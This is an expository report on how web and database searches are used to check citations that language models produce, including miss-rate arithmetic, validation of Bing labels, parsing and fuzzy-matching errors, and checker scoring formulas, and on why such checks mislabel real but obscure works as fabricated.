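# Web search as ground truth for checking what language models claim, and how it mislabels real but obscure sources

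## What a search result can and cannot show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite books and articles that do not exist. To catch such a citation, a person or program usually searches for the work on the web or in a scholarly database and, if nothing comes back, concludes that the model made it up. Researchers use this check to measure how often models invent references, conferences use it to screen submitted papers, and librarians teach it to students. People check ordinary factual statements in much the same way. But a search can turn up a page that seems to confirm a work nobody wrote. It can also miss a real work, because few databases list it or because the reference gives a misspelled, translated or garbled title, and the real work is then wrongly recorded as invented.

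Faculty at the University of the Pacific, in California, had been asking the library how to spot invented references in student work. Gibney (2026), who works there, described trying a program called RefChecker in *RefChecker & Hallucinated Citation Lists*, a post to a mailing list on electronic theses. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe RefChecker as a tool that compares references with records in five scholarly databases and passes suspicious cases to a language model with web search. For one reference list, RefChecker reported two hallucinated citations, but both were real dissertations in the university's own online repository.

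Gibney does not mention whether a student or a chatbot compiled the list, but this hardly matters for the check because RefChecker works from the reference itself. If a model had cited the same two dissertations in answer to a question, RefChecker would presumably have given the same verdict, and a researcher counting that model's fabricated references would have wrongly added two. Gibney could correct the mistake because the dissertations were close at hand, which is seldom the case for someone checking thousands of references from unfamiliar fields.

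### Why evaluators search

A model's own answers are a poor standard for checking its claims. Walters and Wilder noted in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) that fabricated references tend to look legitimate at first glance, and that ChatGPT often answered wrongly when asked whether a citation was correct. Using a second language model as the judge may introduce that model's biases into the measurement, a concern that Zhao, Wang and colleagues raise about automated pipelines in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). Evaluators therefore want a record that the model did not help create.

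References are easier to check this way than most of what a model writes. To check a page of technical prose, somebody has to pick out the separate claims, find evidence on each and weigh it, often with expert knowledge. A reference already has a title, names and a year to check. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), whose first author wrote RefChecker, calls citations "a more auditable surface" for this reason. Zhao and colleagues say that a cited reference either exists or does not. That is true of the work itself, but what a checker learns about it through a search is a separate matter.

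Web search is cheap and can be automated at large scale. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) paid $75 for the 3,000 Bing queries they used to label model-generated titles in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* Zhao and colleagues ran 111 million references through an automated pipeline, far more than any team could look up by hand. Agrawal and colleagues argue that nearly all real titles turn up in a web search, because publishers want people to find their articles, and that an invented title rarely appears by chance, because titles are so specific. Both points fit a computer science paper well, but a dissertation in a single university's repository may have no publisher working to make it visible.

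The same standard is now used well outside research. Fortune (2026) reported that the citation checker from the AI-detection company GPTZero searches the open web and academic databases for each citation's authors, title, venue and link. McMaster University Library advises students to try its own search tool, Google Scholar and a general search engine, and tells those who find no match that "chances are good" the source does not exist. West Hills College's *What if I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me?* answers that ChatGPT "probably hallucinated it".

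Both libraries include "probably" in their advice, but research definitions sometimes omit it. Walters and Wilder, summarising an earlier study of ChatGPT's answers on radiology, define "fabricated" as "could not be found in PubMed or on the open web". *GhostCite* (2026) defines "ghost citations" as references that "cannot be traced or do not exist", which uses one name for both failed searches and non-existent works, though it acknowledges that its invalid citations may include some poorly indexed papers. The two conditions need separate names. A *fabricated reference* cites a work that does not exist. An *unmatched reference* is one for which a check found no matching record, whether or not the work exists.

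For each reference that looked fabricated in their own study, Walters and Wilder supplemented web search by browsing the journal volume or issue it named and searching the publisher's website. A table of contents lists every article in an issue, so an article's absence from it is much stronger evidence of fabrication than its absence from search results. But browsing works only when the reference names a journal, and it will miss a real article if the reference gives the wrong volume.

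### Four questions

Suppose a model states that a certain village school closed in 1931 and cites a dissertation on the schools of the region. People ask a search to settle four questions: whether the dissertation exists, whether the model has its author and year right, whether it supports the 1931 date, and whether the school did close that year. A real dissertation may give another date or leave the school out, and the model's date could be right even if the dissertation doesn't support it.

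One reliable record is enough to show that a work exists, but no number of empty search results can prove that it doesn't, because no index holds everything. Many references also carry a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for a work, and sometimes the code leads nowhere. *MagTrace* (2026), which deals with the literature on magnetism, checks separately whether the DOI resolves and whether the paper exists, so that a real paper with a broken DOI is not labelled a fabrication.

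Checking a citation's details means comparing fields such as authors, year and journal with a database record. A record that omits a field cannot confirm the cited value, as Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) point out in *CiteAnchor*, and the preprint and published version of a paper can legitimately differ in year or venue. Evaluators also disagree about what to call a real work cited with wrong details. Walters and Wilder treat a wrong journal title as a citation error. Tong and colleagues use the label "Fake" both for real works cited with substantive errors and for works that do not exist. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine learning conference ICLR merged the same two classes when it described the references it had flagged. Two published rates of "hallucinated references" may therefore measure different things.

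A verified citation shows that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it, as Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, warns users of academic search tools. Checking support requires reading, and *MagTrace* does this only for papers it has found, comparing each citation with the paper's abstract. If the record has no abstract, *MagTrace* doesn't judge support, and the citation still counts as existing. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a workflow for assessing student dissertations, checks support last and only for a sample, giving priority to the citations behind the central claims, because this step needs judgement, while the existence check needs only a lookup.

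A reference search cannot establish whether a claim is true. A paper may exist, match its citation, and contain the claim that the model attributes to it, and the claim may still be wrong. A model can also attach an invented reference to a true statement, which then has no source but is still true. A checker can search for the statement itself, but the results will be pages whose authors assert or deny it, and someone must then decide whom to believe.

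### Grounded claims and correct claims

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish between whether a claim is *grounded*, meaning it has a basis in the model's training text, and whether it is *correct*, meaning true. For example, the belief that people use only 10% of their brains is false, but a model that repeats it may be reproducing its training text accurately. Agrawal and colleagues use "hallucination" only for output with little or no grounding, so by their definition such an answer is an error but not a hallucination. A model can also produce a correct but ungrounded answer, such as a plausible title that happens to belong to a real paper absent from its training data, though they consider such cases quite rare.

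The distinction matters for search because Agrawal and colleagues wanted to measure grounding but had no access to the training data, so they used web search as a proxy. They reasoned that a title found on the web had probably appeared in the training text too, and they treated an empty result as evidence that it had not. Conferences and librarians run much the same search, but to learn whether a work exists.

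The two readings agree for a well-known paper but can differ for an obscure thesis. A developer may have collected the thesis as training text even though the search engine does not list it. If the model recalls this real work from its training, an empty search result wrongly counts against the model on both readings.

### Four outcomes and their names

A *verifier* is the program or language model that decides whether a reference or claim is real. A *flag* is its verdict that an item is not real. The verifier can be right or wrong whether or not it flags an item, so there are four possible outcomes.

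| | Verifier accepts the item as real | Verifier flags the item as not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The work exists, or the claim is true** | Correct acceptance | False negative |
| **The work does not exist, or the claim is false** | Wrong acceptance, typically after a false hit | Correct flag |

A *false hit* is a search result that appears to confirm a nonexistent work or a false claim. In this report, a *false negative* is always a real work or true claim that the check labels as not real. It is called a negative because the check tests for existence, so a positive result means something was found.

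Papers on fabrication detectors usually name the errors the other way round. A detector tests for fabrication, so a real reference wrongly flagged is a "false positive", and a bad reference the detector misses is a "false negative". Badalova and Mayr use the terms this way in their comparison of five tools, and so do Tong and colleagues.

Some authors mix the conventions. Zhao and colleagues describe a "false positive" challenge that arises because scientific references include sources such as non-English journals, then a few paragraphs later use "false negatives" for items that their own pipeline failed to match. Agrawal and colleagues, whose methods test for grounding, use "false negative" as this report does, for a real title that a method fails to recognise. Anyone comparing published error rates has to check which event each author counted and translate the terms to match.

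The table has no place for an inconclusive search. Several groups have built a third outcome, an *unresolved verdict*, into their checks for such items. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, distinguishes "not found", where every lookup ran and no sufficiently similar record appeared, from "not checked", where a lookup failed or the reference contained too little text to search. *MagTrace* leaves a citation out of the score if its closest match is too similar to reject and too different to accept. When Tong and colleagues cannot trace a faulty citation to one particular work, they withhold a correction and state that this does not mean no related work exists. A verifier with only two labels has to give one of them to each unresolved item, and every real work it labels "not real" is a false negative.

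### The chance of missing a real work

A search can confirm a real work only if three steps succeed in order. First, the *index*, the stored collection of pages or records that a search engine or database searches, must contain the work. The probability of this, c, is the index's *coverage*, the share of real works of a given kind that it contains. Second, the query must retrieve the record, which happens with probability q. A misspelt or translated title can prevent this even when the record is in the index. Third, the verifier must recognise the record as the cited work despite differences in wording, spelling or authors' names, which happens with probability m.

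The search confirms the work with probability c·q·m, and so the chance of missing it is

1 − c·q·m

Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps are not independent. If each factor were 0.95, for example, the product would be about 0.86, and the check would miss about one real work in seven. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so if an index holds only half of all works of some kind, the check will miss at least half of them, however good the query and matching rule are. Consulting several databases improves c, which then becomes the share of works that at least one of them contains.

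All three factors depend on both the tool and the kind of work, so a verifier that does well on conference papers may do badly on theses. The two dissertations at the University of the Pacific could have been missed at any step, and Gibney does not report which. İlter lists theses, workshop papers and technical reports among the works often absent from scholarly indexes, so c is the first factor to suspect.

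The same expression determines how strongly an empty result suggests fabrication. Assume for simplicity that a fabricated reference never produces a false match. A search for one then always comes back empty, while a search for a real work comes back empty with probability 1 − c·q·m. An empty result is therefore 1/(1 − c·q·m) times as likely if the reference is fabricated as if it is real. For the kinds of works that the search finds 99% of the time, this ratio is 100, and an empty result is strong evidence of fabrication. For those it finds half the time, the ratio is 2, and an empty result should shift a checker's opinion only a little.

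## Searching for an exact title: the method and its validation

One common way to check a reference is an *exact-title search*, in which a checker searches for the title in quotation marks and counts any result as proof that the work exists. Much of the method's credibility comes from a test by Agrawal and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2023 and appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in 2024. They mainly wanted to know whether a language model can recognise its own invented references when questioned about them. To score the models' answers, they used Bing to label which references were real.

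### How Bing labelled the titles

They drew 200 topics at random from the ACM Computing Classification System, which divides computer science into 543 specific topics. For each topic they asked each model for the titles of five existing references, which gave 1,000 titles per model. A program then searched for each title, in quotation marks, through the Bing API, which let software query Microsoft's search engine. The program labelled a title "grounded" if Bing returned any results and "hallucinated" if it returned none.

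GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate of the six models, at 46.8%, and Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, had the highest, at 76.7%. ChatGPT's rate was 59.6%. These models are old, and their rates are little guide to how current systems perform. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, reported rates from 11.4% to 56.8% for ten mostly newer models, though that study used scholarly databases instead of Bing and took its topics from four fields.

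Because of Bing's terms of use, Agrawal and colleagues stored only whether a query had returned any results, so nobody can go back through the full set to see which page led the program to accept a title. The queries can't be rerun either, because Microsoft has withdrawn the API.

They also note that a title stays fixed once the work is published, and that Google Scholar and arXiv make academic titles widely available online. Besides their lack of access to the training data, they list as limitations that a yes-or-no label does not fit a generated title that contains a real title or forms part of one, and that all the topics come from computing. They add that curated publication indexes would work better for anyone who only wanted to detect invented references. They do not list Bing's failure to find some real works as a limitation.

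Agrawal and colleagues observed that Bing's quoted search was "more lenient than exact match" and ignored more than differences in capitals and punctuation. They printed 30 of the ChatGPT titles that Bing had accepted, each with the title it matched, and four of the pairs have these larger differences. "Linear logic and its applications" matched "Temporal Linear Logic and Its Applications", and "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" matched a news headline about encryption. This leniency helps find real works whose titles the model has slightly garbled, but it also lets some nonexistent titles through. Their validation therefore applies to Bing's matching as it was in 2023. A program that requires an identical string will miss more real works, but their results don't show how many.

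### Four experts and a hundred titles

To check whether Bing's labels were reliable, Agrawal and colleagues asked four computer scientists to label 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. They were instructed to mark a title as grounded if the search results contained it, or a title close enough that human error could explain the difference. The guide's four worked examples included a title that dropped the word "an" from a real subtitle and one that moved an acronym from the front to the back, both of which counted as grounded. "Theory of Computation: Design and Practise" counted as hallucinated because the closest real title was "Theory of Computation".

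One expert agreed with Bing on all 100 titles and the other three on 99 each. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. When about half the titles are real, two raters would agree on about half by chance, so a single disagreement in 100 gives (0.99 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.98. Bing's kappa was 0.98 with three of the experts and 1.00 with the fourth.

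The kappas between the experts show that only two of the 100 titles were in dispute. Two of the three experts who disagreed with Bing agreed with each other completely, so they must have objected to the same title. The third differed from each of them on two titles, and so must have objected to a different one. The paper doesn't identify the two titles or specify whether the experts thought Bing had missed a real work or accepted an invented one.

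This is very high agreement, but the sample is small for estimating how often Bing misses a real work, because only the real works in it can reveal a miss. If the sample resembled the full set of GPT-4 titles, about 53 of the 100 were real. Take the most favourable case, in which the experts were always right and Bing missed none of the 53. With a true miss rate of p, the probability of seeing no misses would be

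(1 − p)^53

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.055. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out miss rates above about 5.5% and cannot distinguish between lower ones. If one of the disputed titles was a real work that Bing had missed, the limit rises to about 8.6%.

A miss rate of 5.5% would be tolerable for most purposes. By the ratio given earlier, an empty result would still be about 18 times as likely for a fabricated reference as for a real one. Correcting for the misses would lower GPT-4's rate from 46.8% to about 44%.

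Agrawal and colleagues also published a closer inspection of 120 titles, 60 that Bing had accepted and 60 that it had flagged, and concluded that the vast majority of the labels were right. One flag looks wrong, because the closest match they list for GPT-4's title "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" has exactly the same title and is in HeinOnline, a subscription database of legal publications. This title is grounded by the experts' rule, so Bing seems to have missed a real work. The inspection covered 30 of GPT-4's 468 flagged titles, and one error in 30 would mean about 16 real works among the 468, or a miss rate of just under 3%. One case is far too few for an estimate, but it fits the limit of 5.5%. The missed work's subject may also be relevant, since law is at the edge of what a computing taxonomy covers.

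### Blind spots that Bing and the experts share

A larger sample would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but it would not fix a more basic weakness: the experts were searching the web too. Agrawal and colleagues gave them a Google link for every title and told them to look at the results. The two sample links in the published version run the same kind of quoted-title search on Google, restricted to pages dated no later than 30 September 2021. The experts could use other tools such as Google Scholar, but the labelling rule still referred to what "the search results yield". Read strictly, it required an expert to mark a thesis as hallucinated if no search engine listed it, even if the expert owned a copy.

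Comparing two searchers can reveal a missed work only if one of them finds it. Suppose that ten of the 100 titles had belonged to real works with no trace online. Neither Bing nor Google would have returned anything for them, and all four experts would have written "hallucinated". Agreement on those ten titles would have been perfect, and the kappas would have looked excellent despite the errors.

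The limit of 5.5% therefore applies only to works that a person can find with Google. The validation is good evidence about two of the three factors introduced earlier, the query (q) and the matching (m), and about how Bing's index compares with Google's. It provides almost no evidence about the third factor, coverage (c). It shows that an automated quoted search in Bing gave nearly the same answers as a careful computer scientist using Google, which is useful to anyone who would otherwise pay people to do the searching.

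Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023) used Google in much the same way in medicine. For *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, they had ChatGPT write 50 research proposals and checked the 178 references in them. Five researchers independently searched Google, Scopus and PubMed for each reference, its title and its DOI, with personalised results switched off. They counted a reference as real if they found any part of the article, even only the abstract. Sixty-nine references had DOIs that did not exist or belonged to other articles. The searches found 41 of these 69 references, and the researchers called the remaining 28, about 16% of the total, "undoubtedly the product of AI hallucination".

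Their list of limitations does not support the word "undoubtedly", because they concede that relying on Google may not be entirely reliable when some valid references are not indexed or sit behind paywalls. Agreement among the five was again very high, with a kappa of 0.96 and only five discrepancies, which they resolved by discussion. But five people who type the same title into the same engines will mostly get the same results, so their agreement shows that they recorded those results consistently. Many of the 28 may well have been invented, since ChatGPT often invented references at the time, but the study's method cannot distinguish an invented article from an unindexed one.

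The same weakness affects later work in which people review a program's flags. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of computational linguistics papers, the reviewers first followed whatever link, DOI or page numbers a citation gave. If these were missing or insufficient, they searched the web for the title, and they classified the citation as hallucinated if they found no matching paper. *GhostCite* relies on manual verification to identify real but poorly indexed works among the flagged citations, with independent reviewers double-checking each flag. A second reviewer will catch the first one's careless mistakes, but finding an unindexed work requires looking somewhere the earlier searches did not reach.

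Two rechecks show how much the result depends on where one searches. Naser used GPT-4.1-mini, a language model with web search, to recheck 75 citations that a pipeline using three scholarly databases had classified as hallucinated. The model classified 8 of them (10.7%) as real. Naser treats this figure as an indication of the pipeline's false-negative rate, but it measures the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of real works that were missed. Any real work that neither the databases nor the web search could find is still among the other 67. İlter reviewed references from survey papers on language models and identified 19 as real works that were absent from the indexes his program had queried. For the hard cases, he had searched publishers' pages, conference archives and the general web.

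Human labelers can avoid relying on an empty search if the labeling rule requires positive evidence of fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, classifies a reference as hallucinated only if it contains "verifiably fabricated bibliographic information". A real title attributed to people who did not write it would qualify. However, this rule may miss invented works that contain no checkable false detail.

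### Famous works in a well-indexed field

The real works in the validation were probably easy to find, even compared with other works in computing. Among the GPT-4 titles that the Bing search classified as real, Agrawal and colleagues list *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, *Database System Concepts* and *Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach*. All three are standard textbooks with publishers' pages, library records and thousands of mentions online.

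Models answering from memory tend to name highly cited works. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, found that models reproduce a paper's details more accurately the more citations it has, and almost word for word above roughly 1,000 citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Algaba and colleagues, who removed the citations from 166 machine learning papers and asked three models to suggest the missing references. Between 64% and 68% of the suggestions were real, and the median citation count of the real ones was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' original references.

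Naser's figures also suggest that models tend to name famous works, since the confirmed references of the ten models had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130. This evidence is partly circular, however, because only references in the databases could be confirmed, so any obscure real works that the models named but the databases lacked dropped out before the median was taken. The experiment with the 166 papers may have the same problem if it also relied on a database to decide which suggestions were real. The tendency is probably genuine, since Niimi's explanation is plausible (a much-cited title appears many times in the training data), but search-based checks may exaggerate it.

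This tendency makes the Bing labels more trustworthy for GPT-4's computing titles in 2023, because few of the real works would have been missing from every search engine. It also makes the validation harder to extend to other references. A reference list written by a person has no particular leaning towards textbooks, and a historian's may consist largely of theses, local journals and archival reports. A newer model may also recall less famous works than GPT-4 did, or look them up. If so, a search will miss more of its real references, and the same check will mislabel more of them than it did for GPT-4.

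### The missing test on obscure works

To test exact-title search on obscure works, a researcher could take a list of works confirmed to be real without a web search, such as books in a library's holdings, then search for each title in quotation marks and count the empty results. No such test appears to exist in the preprint literature on citation checking.

The newer benchmarks don't fill the gap, because their compilers chose real references that were easy to find. *CiteAudit* (2026) takes its real citations from public bibliographic repositories and open-access sources. The valid entries in *HALLMARK*'s main dataset are mostly papers from major machine learning conferences, and each title had to appear in at least two databases to be included. A verifier can score well on such entries and still fail on a dissertation. *HALLMARK* also includes a supplement of 172 valid citations that ChatGPT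 produced on 42 topics from many disciplines, but these too are works that a model could reproduce from memory and human checkers could find.

Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools under conditions closer to ordinary use, with 71 hand-verified references from three scholarly documents. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of them. Some of those flags concerned details such as the venue, and the tools relied mainly on databases, so these counts are not miss rates for exact-title search. They do show that a checker can fall far below 99% agreement on real bibliographies.

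Theciosest study to the missing test is Hug and Brändle's *The coverage of Microsoft Academic* (2017), which predates the problem. They examined whether Microsoft's scholarly database, which drew most of its data from web pages indexed by Bing, was complete enough for counting citations. They searched it for the exact titles of 91,215 items from the University of Zurich's repository, whose editors check every record, and retrieved 51.2% of them. In a subset from 2008 to 2015, the database covered 82.8% of the English publications but only 8.2% of those in other languages. In a related set, it covered 12.9% of the dissertations. Coverage was much better in computer science, where it included at least two-thirds of the publications.

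These are not miss rates for web search. A quoted search on Google or Bing might well have found many of the missing items, at least through the repository's own pages, and both engines have changed since Hug and Brändle collected their data in 2016. But their study used a list of real works that did not depend on the search under test, which the later validation lacks. To bring the 95% upper limit on web search's miss rate down to 1%, the same design would need about 300 works with no misses. It would also need a separate sample of that size for each kind of work, since a result for English journal articles would not apply to German dissertations.

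## How the wording of a query decides what is found

A checker can miss a work even when the index contains it. It has to read the reference off the page, split it into fields such as title and authors, build a query and compare the results with the reference. A mistake at any of these steps lowers q, the probability that the query retrieves the record, or m, the probability that the verifier recognises it. Often the mistake is in the reference itself. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) cites studies from 2000 and 2008, long before chatbots were writing references, in which between 25% and 54% of references contained at least one error.

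### Reading the reference off the page

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no digital object, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. But when his program extracted the citations from PDF files, it lost the spaces between words and included the text after a DOI as part of it, so valid DOIs looked invented.

In November he read the same bibliographies from the LaTeX source, the typesetting files that authors submit with a preprint, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). The first program had flagged 939 citations, of which 731 matched entries in the source files. None of those 731 was fabricated. The program had extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

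In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) gave checkers the same references as PDF bibliographies and as BibTeX, a format with a labelled field for each part of a reference. Hallucinator, an open-source checker, wrongly flagged 31 of 1,023 real references (3%) from BibTeX but 99 of 579 (17%) from PDF. The PDFs contained 1,015 real references, so Hallucinator apparently lost more than 400 before checking them. CiteTracer, which Li and colleagues built, wrongly flagged 3.3% from BibTeX and 6.8% from PDF. The chatbot GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged slightly fewer from PDF (4.9%) than from BibTeX (5.9%), so the errors depend on the parser as well as the file format.

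Author lists are especially hard to parse. In CiteTracer, a parser with fixed rules extracted them correctly 85.6% of the time, and adding a language model raised this to 98.2%. But a language model can split the same reference differently on different runs. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, warn that these differences can change the query, the record it retrieves and sometimes the verdict.

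BibTeX and LaTeX files cause further problems. İlter found 18 real works whose entries had been damaged, for example by typesetting macros that the program had not expanded. Abbonato's tool strips formatting commands before searching, because people often paste references straight from a manuscript. *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (2025) describes a useful fallback. If the first match fails, the program runs the raw reference through GROBID, a tool that extracts bibliographic fields, and searches again with whatever GROBID adds.

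### What search engines do with a quoted title

According to Google's *How we're improving search results when you use quotes*, a quoted search returns only pages that contain the exact words, though Google treats some punctuation as spaces. Searching for a quoted title with one typo will therefore return only pages that repeat the typo. Google recommends trying an ordinary search first, because a quoted one can miss pages that use closely related words.

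A quoted search for a paper's main title also finds pages that give the full title, because the main title is part of it. If the query includes the subtitle, the search misses pages that give only the main title.

Other engines follow different rules. According to Microsoft's help page *Advanced search options*, quotation marks in Bing find the exact words in a phrase, but Bing uses only the first ten terms of a query. Microsoft does not explain how the limit applies inside quotation marks. If each word counts as a term, Bing would ignore a typing error or an invented ending after the tenth word of a title. DuckDuckGo tries to show related results when a quoted phrase finds few or no results, and acknowledges that some of its search syntax does not work correctly on all queries. A checker who counted any DuckDuckGo result as proof that a title is real would accept many invented ones.

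The Bing API that Agrawal and colleagues used could also change the query. Microsoft's documentation for the *QueryContext* interface gives the example of "saling downwind", which Bing replaced with "sailing downwind" unless the program requested the original spelling. The documentation does not specify whether quotation marks prevented this, but such corrections may explain some of the leniency that Agrawal and colleagues observed. Spelling correction helps find misspelt titles, but it could also wrongly change a correct title that contains a rare name or a foreign word.

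Google Scholar's *Search Help* recommends putting a title in quotation marks, but the search engine also accepts a whole pasted reference or a few remembered words, such as "einstein rosen podolsky 1935". These looser queries can find a record that the quoted title misses. The record may be wrong, since Google Scholar extracts bibliographic details automatically. A correction made on the source website usually takes six to nine months or longer to appear.

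### Names and titles that differ from the record

Diacritics and transliteration mainly affect authors' names. The Russian mathematician Chebyshev also appears in print as Tchebycheff and Tschebyscheff. CheckIfExist, Abbonato's tool, looks for each family name from the database record in the text of the reference, so it would miss his name if the record and the reference spelled it differently. A program that deletes every character outside the plain alphabet turns Müller into "mller", which no longer matches Muller.

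*sciwrite-lint* (2026), another checking tool, allows for initials, reversed names and transliterations when it compares author names. Li and colleagues put nicknames and transliterated names in a middle category, "potential", for cases a person should inspect. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 78% of these references from BibTeX, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 20%.

Translated titles are harder to match because the two versions may share hardly any words. Einstein's "Zur Elektrodynamik bewegter Körper", for example, is "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies" in English. That paper is famous enough to be found under either title, but an obscure work may have a record in only one language. Allowing for spelling differences won't match one title to the other, so the checker has to search for the original title or rely on the author, year and journal.

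Authors also rename papers between preprint and publication. The arXiv interface that İlter used returns only a paper's latest title, so he also compared each reference with the title of the first version. In 57 of the references he examined in more detail, the closest record had the same authors but a different title, and 54 of these were real works.

### Scoring how similar two titles are

*Fuzzy matching* accepts a record whose title or authors are similar enough to the reference, even if they are not identical. Many programs measure this with the Levenshtein distance, lev(a, b), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Abbonato converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

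similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two strings. Take one of the pairs that the four experts in the Bing validation agreed to treat as the same work:

- Effective Classification using Negative Mining (ECNM)
- ECNM: Effective Classification with Negative Mining

Abbonato first converts both titles to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits, which leaves 46 characters in the first title and 45 in the second. Moving "ecnm" to the front takes eight edits (four insertions and four deletions), and changing "using" to "with" takes another four. The distance is therefore 12, and the similarity is

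1 − 12/46 ≈ 0.74

İlter requires 0.85 for a match, so he would have had to review this pair by hand.

Sorting the words alphabetically before comparing them solves this problem. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) uses this kind of score and requires at least 0.90 for the title, a partial match on the authors, and the same surname for the first author. After sorting, the two ECNM titles differ only in "using" and "with", so Abbonato's formula gives 1 − 4/51, or 0.92, counting spaces.

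But invented titles can score just as well. Agrawal and colleagues describe a hallucinated title, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", that closely resembles a real one ending in "for Grid Computing". Or suppose a model invents "ECNM: Effective Classification with Relative Mining". The same formula gives these scores:

| Title compared with the real one | Original word order | Words sorted |
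|---|---|---|
| ECNM with the acronym at the end (same work) | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| "in Cloud" for "for Grid" (invented) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| "Relative" for "Negative" (invented) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Both invented titles score higher than the real work when the words are kept in their original order. Sorting the words moves the cloud computing title below the real work, but "Relative Mining" still scores highest. A threshold low enough to accept the real work would therefore also accept "Relative Mining".

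Missing subtitles cause the opposite problem from the one in quoted search. The main title of İlter's paper, "Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?", has a similarity of only 0.38 to the full title because the subtitle is longer than the main title. İlter therefore also compares one title with each part of the other, split at a colon or question mark. He requires every substantive word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record, which should catch a title with "cloud" in place of "grid" but may miss one with "relative" in place of "negative".

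### Where to put the threshold

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared three title thresholds on 115 citations that people had checked. The published accuracy, F1 and recall figures imply that 34 of the citations were real and 81 were not, and they also give the counts for the 95% threshold:

| Required similarity | Real works missed, of 34 | Fabrications accepted, of 81 |
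|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 24 |
| 90% | 3 | 8 |
| 95% | 6 | 5 |

The study adopted a 90% threshold. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% caught 16 more fabrications but wrongly flagged two more real works. Raising it to 95% caught another three fabrications but wrongly flagged another three real works, mostly because of small differences such as subtitles.

This balance depends on the share of citations that are fabricated, which was 70% here. In an ordinary bibliography, almost every reference is real. At the same rates, a list of 1,000 real works would produce about 29 wrong flags with the 80% threshold and about 176 with the 95% one. These projections are rough because the counts behind them are small, but they suggest that a threshold tuned on a chatbot's references will often be too strict for a bibliography written by a person.

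*Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, AAAI 2026) compared exact and fuzzy lookup in a pilot on about 200 citations. Exact lookup of title and first author detected about 65% of the hallucinated citations. Adding fuzzy search raised this to about 75%, with some false positives where titles and authors were similar. By the paper's estimates, the sample contained only about 25 to 33 hallucinated citations, so fuzzy search detected only two or three more.

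The direction of the change is also odd, because fuzzy search matches more references and so, on its own, should leave fewer fabrications unmatched. The gain may come from how the pipeline classified partly correct references, but the paper doesn't explain it. It also doesn't report how many real works each method missed, which one would need to know to choose between them.

### How current checkers combine the fields

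CheckIfExist searches Crossref, the main registry of DOIs for scholarly works, and then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the result looks doubtful. When the title similarity is above 80% but the author similarity is below 90%, it subtracts half the gap between the author similarity and 100% from the title score. A real work whose title matches perfectly but whose authors all appear under another transliteration would score 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50, before further penalties for mismatched authors. CheckIfExist reports that a work exists only if its score is above 50, so it would not report that this one exists.

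The fallback search can make the problem worse. In the published pseudocode, an author counts as confirmed only if all three databases list that person for the work, and any other author found counts as suspect. If the program follows this rule literally, every author becomes suspect when one database lacks the paper. It may handle this case more sensibly, but Abbonato reports no error rates.

Neralla and colleagues tested the reference checker on AtomGPT.org, a website with AI tools for science. It scores the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines them:

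S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The tool labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. It labelled 66 of 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. Titles were a poor guide because their similarity to the closest real paper averaged 62, while author similarity averaged 8. If the tool cannot extract the authors, it uses the title score in place of the author score, which is how two of the six fabrications were labelled verified.

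The test included no real references, and Neralla and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. A real work could fail under the formula. If a typing error lowers the title score to 90, the authors' names don't match because of transliteration, and an abbreviated journal name scores 30, the total is 54 + 0 + 4.5 = 58.5, which counts as "likely hallucinated".

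Mismatched authors are also much weaker evidence of fabrication in ordinary bibliographies than this test suggests. İlter's second search picked out 67 references whose closest record had a similar or identical title but different authors. Only four were fabricated, and at least 44 were real works.

*sciwrite-lint* starts with a deliberately loose query made up of the first author's surname and the title without quotation marks, and compares up to ten results. It multiplies its scores for title, authors, year and venue, and requires a product of at least 0.70. A few small differences can therefore cause a failure. For example, a title score of 0.85 and an author score of 0.80 give 0.68, which fails even if the year and venue match perfectly.

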